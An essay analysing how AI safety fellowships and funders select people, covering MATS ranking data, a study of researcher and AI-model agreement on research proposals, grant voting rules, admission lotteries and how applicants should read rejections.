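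| Research area | People ranked | Research skills | Machine-learning engineering | Software engineering | Mathematics | Soft skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 41 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 1.16 | 0.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 60 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| Control and oversight | 59 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, strongly preferred applicants who were good at mathematics. A mathematics score one standard deviation higher roughly tripled an applicant's odds of being ranked. In control and oversight, where researchers look for ways to monitor and restrain AI systems, it raised the odds by only about 16 per cent. MATS describes the effect in control and oversight as strongly negative, but its table shows a small positive one.

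The difference over mathematics is probably real, since it is large and fits the work. The smaller differences are less certain, because each row depends on at most 60 successful applicants and MATS reports no margins of error. One of them is also hard to explain, since people who test for dangerous capabilities have no obvious reason to object to soft skills.

The evidence that individual streams differ is weaker than it looks. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* reports correlations between the central score and each stream's ranking that range from −0.60 to 0.88 across 25 streams, with a median of 0.20. MATS suggests asking the streams with negative correlations what they look for. But most of those streams ranked only five to 13 people, and correlations in such small groups vary widely by chance. If every stream had the same weak preference for high scorers,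 the correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.41, close to the actual figure of about 0.43.

### Judging research proposals

Mentors and funders also have to judge ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI safety researchers agree about research proposals, to test whether AI models could make the same judgments. The study recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field, from MATS and from Constellation, a research centre.

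Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, most of them derived from real proposals for Anthropic's fellowship. Four researchers scored the three proposals for each question from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores.

Before the discussions, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. They agreed 53 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. That sounds terrible, but agreement on pairs is always a modest-looking number when single-rater reliability is low. If scores follow bell curves, two reviewers with a reliability of r will prefer the same proposal with this probability:

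agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

At a reliability of 0.2, common among grant reviewers, the formula gives 56 per cent agreement. Agreement of 53 per cent corresponds to a reliability of about 0.09, but with 370 comparisons the difference between 53 and 56 per cent could easily be chance. Range restriction may also have lowered agreement, because the researchers saw only proposals that had survived several rounds of filtering by a language model. They also had only about six minutes to judge each proposal and four more for discussion.

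After discussion, agreement with the other pair fell from 53 to 49 per cent across all judgments. It rose only where the researcher reported strong confidence, from 59 to 68 per cent. Discussion also did not bring Pier's mock panels closer to one another.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort the causes of disagreement. In 23 per cent of cases the researchers disagreed on factual questions, such as how well a technique would work on other models. In 21 per cent they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In 17 per cent one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one did not know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading would remove some of this disagreement, but the two largest causes would remain.

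For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had strong confidence after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that person's choice 77 per cent of the time. Someone would reach the same rate by recognising the preferred proposal in 54 pairs out of 100 and guessing in the other 46, getting half of those right. Because the pairs were chosen for being clear-cut, agreement would be lower on close decisions at a funding line.

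The 77 per cent figure is an estimate because, for many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals. In those cases, Baig and colleagues compared one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. Where the same person had scored both, agreement was 83 per cent, but this comparison was possible for only 50 of the 92 pairs.

The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, the best would also be expected to score about 60 per cent. Two results still suggest that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it was allowed to reason for longer, and it scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the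 same question, models gave too much weight to how closely each one answered it.

Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on this test. It used only 92 pairs, so small differences between models mean little. Still, the results suggest that a programme should not expect a general-purpose model to reproduce experienced researchers' preferences between proposals. They are weaker evidence about whether models can judge applicants, whose CVs and past work contain other kinds of evidence.

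### Grants that depend on one enthusiast

Funders of individual AI safety researchers often rely on a few people who know the field. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants for AI safety research and training, has one fund manager investigate each application and recommend a decision. The fund said in 2023 that other managers could then vote on a scale from −5 to +5, and that an application needed an average above a set threshold to be funded.

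Fund managers have said that one enthusiastic colleague was often enough to get a grant approved. When votes are averaged, this can happen if the other voters are mildly positive. If the threshold were 2.5, an application with one vote of 5 and two of 1.5 would pass with an average of 2.7, but one with a vote of 5 and two of 0 would fail with an average of 1.7. The enthusiast therefore has less power than the holder of a golden ticket, unless the others defer to the person who studied the application most closely.

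The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, deliberately gives more weight to advisers who are enthusiastic about an applicant. In its 2025 process, each adviser estimated how valuable the first dollars given to an applicant would be and how quickly the value of additional dollars would fall. Software then turned these estimates into proposed grants, so an applicant whom one adviser valued highly could receive money even if the others were unconvinced.

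Both approaches make an applicant's result depend heavily on who reads the application. They could still choose well if the enthusiast knows something the others don't, but no one could tell this from the voting records alone. If managers have all read the same recommendation, their close agreement would be weak evidence that another manager, starting from the application, would have recommended the same grant.

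## What the evidence implies for choosing AI safety fellows and grantees

An AI safety fellowship could fill half its places by lottery and lose little in the quality of its fellows. But the lottery would save little time and hardly help applicants without connections. The best reason to hold one is to measure how the fellowship affects people's careers, which nobody in the field has done properly.

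No AI safety programme appears to have chosen people by lottery. Some people in effective altruism have suggested sorting conference applicants into groups and holding a lottery among the middle group. Others replied that organisers who have read enough to sort the applicants can choose between them in seconds, and that even a snap judgement may be better than chance.

### A draw for half the places

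Suppose a fellowship has 600 finalists and 120 places, roughly as MATS did in summer 2026. It admits the 60 with the best scores, draws the other 60 by lottery from the next 120, and rejects the remaining 420. If scores correlate at 0.5 with later performance, the fellows will perform on average 0.65 standard deviations better than the average finalist. Admitting the 120 with the best scores would raise this to 0.70.

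| How the fellowship fills 120 places | Average performance, correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 120 best scores | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 100 outright, 20 drawn from the next 40 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 60 outright, 60 drawn from the next 120 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 60 outright, 60 drawn from the next 240 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| All 120 drawn from the top 240 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

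These figures use the same bell-curve model as the earlier examples. A correlation of 0.5 means that scores explain a quarter of the variation in performance, about as much as application data explained in MATS's ninth cohort before correcting for the number of predictors. The loss would grow if scores were more accurate, the draw were wider, or the lottery put off strong applicants. If six of the top 60 went elsewhere and people from the draw replaced them, average performance would fall by another 0.02.

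Averages may be the wrong measure if a few people produce most of the value. Kairos (2026), which runs several AI safety training programmes, assumes this and concentrates on roughly the top tenth of participants in SPAR, its research programme. Someone who rates applicants for ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, thinks the best three participants in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined.

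Suppose only the 12 most able of the 600 finalists matter. At a correlation of 0.5, the fellowship would admit about 7.9 of them by rank, 7.5 with the draw, and 2.4 if it chose all its fellows at random. The draw would therefore lose about one more of them every two or three cohorts than ranking would, which could be serious if that person would have founded an important organisation. But ranking would already miss about four of the 12 in every cohort.

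The ML4Good reviewer also says that people who only just get in almost never become the best participants. If so, the exceptional applicants are mostly in the top 60, and the draw would exclude even fewer of them. Other evidence suggests that exceptional people are harder to identify than this. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, cites a senior researcher's assessments of 60 junior colleagues. The two who did best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". A programme that ranked people on such impressions would probably have missed at least one of them even without a lottery.

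### What the draw would save, and for whom

The fellowship would still have to score all 600 finalists to find the top 180, but it could skip interviews for the 120 people in the draw. If each interview takes an hour, that would save 120 hours, or little more than one hour per mentor in a programme with about 100 mentors, like MATS.

A lottery might save applicants more time if it were held earlier in the selection process. Pivotal, a research fellowship, asks shortlisted candidates for a video interview, a task set by the mentor and a personal interview. If it held a draw before these steps, the losers would avoid all three, but mentors would have to accept people they had never tested.

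A lottery might also do little to help applicants who know nobody in the field. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026) reports that in summer 2026 mentors ranked 19.6 per cent of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2 per cent of the others. Suppose the whole gap came from a uniform advantage in scores, and mentors had filled half of these places by score and the rest by a draw among the next-highest scorers, with two candidates for each place. The rates would still have been about 19.0 and 7.3 per cent, because most applicants without such a referee would have scored too low to enter the draw.

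Mentors may be right to value some of these references, since fellows who had them in the previous cohort got slightly better ratings. They may put too much weight on others, such as those from academic machine learning. Mentors in summer 2026 ranked 11.3 per cent of applicants with a referee from that field and 7.1 per cent of those without one. But MATS found that fellows in the previous cohort with such referees were rated 0.49 points lower out of 10 than the rest. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only 86 people, all of whom had already been selected. A programme that wanted to help outsiders could hide referees' names until reviewers had given their first scores, which would probably help more than a lottery.

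### Finding out what the fellowship does

Thomas-Walters examined 17 AI safety training programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Many programmes report the number of former participants who now work in the field, but some of these people would have entered it anyway. In a MATS survey, 30 per cent of former fellows said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people with that much motivation might well have found another route into the field.

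In the example, each draw would produce 60 winners and 60 losers who differed only by chance. One round could reliably detect only a large effect of about half a standard deviation. Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 350 people, or three rounds. With two rounds a year and 18 months of follow-up, the results would arrive nearly three years after the first round began. A programme with 30 places would have only 30 people in each draw and would need 12 rounds to detect the same effect, so small programmes would have to pool their results.

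The comparison would weaken if losers joined similar programmes. About a quarter of the applicants to MATS in summer 2026 had applied before, so many losers would presumably try again. If 30 per cent of them got an equivalent fellowship soon afterwards, the difference between the groups would shrink by 30 per cent, and the study would need twice as many people. One commenter on Thomas-Walters's article suggested giving losers a certificate stating that they had qualified. That seems fair, but if employers valued the certificate, the study would underestimate the fellowship's effect.

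Comparing the winners and losers of a draw could also make a fellowship look more useful to the field than it is. If a winner gets a job that a loser would otherwise have got, the winners do better but the field gains no researchers. To measure this, the programme would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead.

Other career programmes have randomised admission. COOP Careers' *Randomized control trial FAQs* describes a lottery-like process for a fellowship that helps graduates from low-income families find better jobs. Adhar, Odhiambo and Poensgen (2026) randomly offered high-achieving African students mentoring and money for graduate-school applications. Enrolment in Europe or North America was 16 per cent in the control group and nearly twice that among students who received the offer.

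The closest example to AI safety is less encouraging. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* reports trials of an online course with 321 applicants and of advice calls with 134. The organisation randomly turned away about half of each group and surveyed everyone six months later. The people turned away were less likely to reply, so the apparent benefits may partly reflect who answered. Another research group reanalysed the data and found no statistically significant differences. Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn, which avoids the problem of missing replies, and an AI safety programme could do the same.

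In the comments on Thomas-Walters's article, Ryan Kidd of MATS opposed randomising a round. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so he thinks that every cohort counts and that the results would come too late to be much use. The loss to each cohort looks small on the numbers above, but the delay is a serious problem. Kairos now thinks its most promising participants start to have an impact within five to nine months. Even if nine months of follow-up were enough, three rounds would take about two years.

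Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people just above and just below the admission line, using data that programmes already have. This would be quicker than a draw and would not affect any cohort, but the results would be harder to interpret. In the example, people ranked 61 to 120 would outperform those ranked 121 to 180 by 0.18 standard deviations even if the fellowship did nothing for them. An analyst could adjust for scores, but would then need about four times as many people as a draw would. At MATS, mentors' rankings decide the final places, so there is no single cutoff score. The programme could instead compare the people it admitted with the 63 or so on its waiting list.

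A programme could start with that comparison, since it costs almost nothing. It should publish its method and measures of success before running the analysis, because otherwise it could run the analysis privately and release only a flattering result. A lottery would be worth adding if several programmes agreed to pool their results.

### Mentors and their fellows

MATS's mentors are volunteers, and Kidd says the programme cannot make them take fellows they do not want. A fellowship could avoid this problem by holding the lottery only among people a mentor has already approved. In summer 2026 mentors ranked 189 people, close to the 180 in the example who would either get in outright or enter the lottery. A mentor with two places could take their first choice and fill the other place by a lottery between their next two.

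A separate draw for each mentor would also disrupt the matching less than one large draw, because the winners of a large draw might find their preferred mentors already full. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* reports that 66 of the 108 people who committed to a place got one of their top three choices. Mentors could still get around the draw by naming only the people they most wanted, so the programme would have to require a third name.

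### Small grants and large grants

A draw is easier to organise for small grants to independent researchers than for fellowships, because no mentor can veto the choice. Grant funders can also divide their money, which fellowships can't. A fund with ten equally good applicants and money for five six-month grants could pay all ten for three months. That may be better than a draw if three months is long enough to produce something useful.

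Some AI safety grants could do harm, for example by speeding up the development of dangerous systems or by damaging a campaign's reputation with legislators. The risk is lower in a fellowship, where a mentor supervises the work, though researchers still disagree about whether some kinds of safety research help. A grantmaker should therefore let reviewers veto applications before any lottery. But if three reviewers each independently vetoed 5 per cent of good applications by mistake, the fund would lose about 14 per cent of them. Reviewers should have to give reasons for each veto, and a second person should check those reasons.

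Large grants are poorly suited to lotteries. Few organisations compete for them, so there may not be a group of similarly strong applicants to draw from, and thorough investigation is cheap compared with the size of the grant. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, gave Kairos 50 million dollars for two years. Another month of investigation that cost 20,000 dollars would pay for itself if it raised the expected value of such a grant by 0.04 per cent.

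Donors' trust matters for all three. An organisation that relies on one large funder could lose most of its income if that funder thought a lottery showed poor judgement. A fellowship can reduce this risk by agreeing the design with its funder first and presenting the draw as a trial. A fund that makes small grants with money from the public has less opportunity to explain a lottery to each donor. But donors also have reason to distrust programmes that report successes without a comparison group.

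### Other ways to choose better

If the only aim is to choose better fellows, getting more independent reviews works better than a lottery. Suppose the scores in the example come from three reviewers with a single-rater reliability of 0.2. Instead of drawing lots, the fellowship could get two more reviews for each of the 120 people in the middle group and admit the best 60. This would take 240 reviews, and the fellows' average performance would be about 0.77, compared with 0.65 under the lottery and 0.70 under the original ranking. The fellowship could still draw lots among the few people whose scores remained close.

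Work trials might add information that applications do not contain. MATS's written test of research judgement helped predict which applicants mentors wanted, although there is no evidence yet that it predicts how well fellows do. But giving a five-hour task to the 120 applicants in the middle would take up 600 hours of their time, and an unpaid task favours people with free time.

When several funders judge applications differently, an unusual applicant has more than one chance of being funded, but so does a harmful project. If each of five funders has an independent 10 per cent chance of approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one approves it is 41 per cent. Funders of risky work should therefore share specific concerns about harm with each other, even if they make their other decisions separately.

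Programmes are also starting to share information about applicants. Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a database of programme participants and job applicants who have agreed to be included, and hopes to add joint applications for several programmes. Sharing is attractive when applications grow as fast as SPAR's, which rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) suggests that programmes also refer applicants they narrowly rejected directly to one another, but expresses doubt that they would trust each other's judgement enough.

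Sharing assessments between programmes saves time but makes their decisions less independent. If one reviewer underestimates an applicant and every other programme sees the verdict, the mistake could hurt that person's later applications too. Programmes could reduce this risk by sharing work samples and test results instead of overall ratings, or by hiding earlier ratings until their own reviewers have scored the application. Kairos lets candidates opt out at any time and see everything on their profile, which should help them correct factual errors.

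### What a rejection tells an applicant

An applicant learns almost nothing about their ability from one rejection by a very selective programme. Suppose an applicant thinks they are equally likely to be average for the pool or better than 90 per cent of it. Suppose also that the programme admits 5.7 per cent of applicants, as MATS did, using scores that correlate at 0.5 with ability. It would reject the average applicant 97 per cent of the time and the stronger one 86 per cent of the time. A rejection would therefore lower the probability that the applicant is the stronger one only from 50 to 47 per cent.

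Several rejections are stronger evidence than one, but how much stronger depends on whether the programmes make the same mistakes. They may do so because they use similar criteria, ask the same referees or see each other's ratings.

| Rejections | Probability of being the stronger applicant, if programmes err independently | If half of the error is shared | If all of it is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
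| 1 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 5 | 36% | 41% | 47% |
| 10 | 24% | 38% | 47% |

The table assumes that all the programmes are equally selective and attract similar applicants. A rejection from a less selective programme is stronger evidence against an applicant, because a strong applicant would usually have got in.

Rejections by several mentors in the same programme should count for little more than a single rejection, since the mentors read much the same material. MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* found that applying to more mentors made little difference to an applicant's chances after controlling for applicant quality.

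The stage at which an applicant is rejected matters more. MATS's first screen in summer 2026 removed only about 10 per cent of applicants. If that screen were as accurate as the final decision in the example, failing it would lower the probability of being the stronger applicant from 50 to 16 per cent. But a language model did the screening, so an applicant who fails should also check whether the form left out or obscured something important. An applicant whom a mentor ranked but could not take has good reason to think they were close to being selected.

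MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that mentors ranked 15.2 per cent of returning applicants and 6.2 per cent of first-timers. Among applicants who reached the mentors in the empirical track, they ranked 25.9 and 14.6 per cent respectively. MATS describes this as a much narrower gap, but returning applicants were still 1.8 times as likely to be ranked. Mentors therefore want some people whom the programme once turned down. This does not show that reapplying would help everyone, because some returning applicants had probably improved and many weaker applicants may not have tried again.

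An applicant with several rejections could look for evidence that does not depend on the same criteria and referees, such as research that an outside expert is willing to criticise. The rejection letter may also help, but only if the programme sends different letters to different people. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* found that nearly all the programmes whose letters it examined tell applicants to try again, so applicants cannot tell from that advice how close they came. ML4Good, by contrast, has seven versions of its letter, including separate ones for near misses, overqualified applicants and people who applied to the wrong track.
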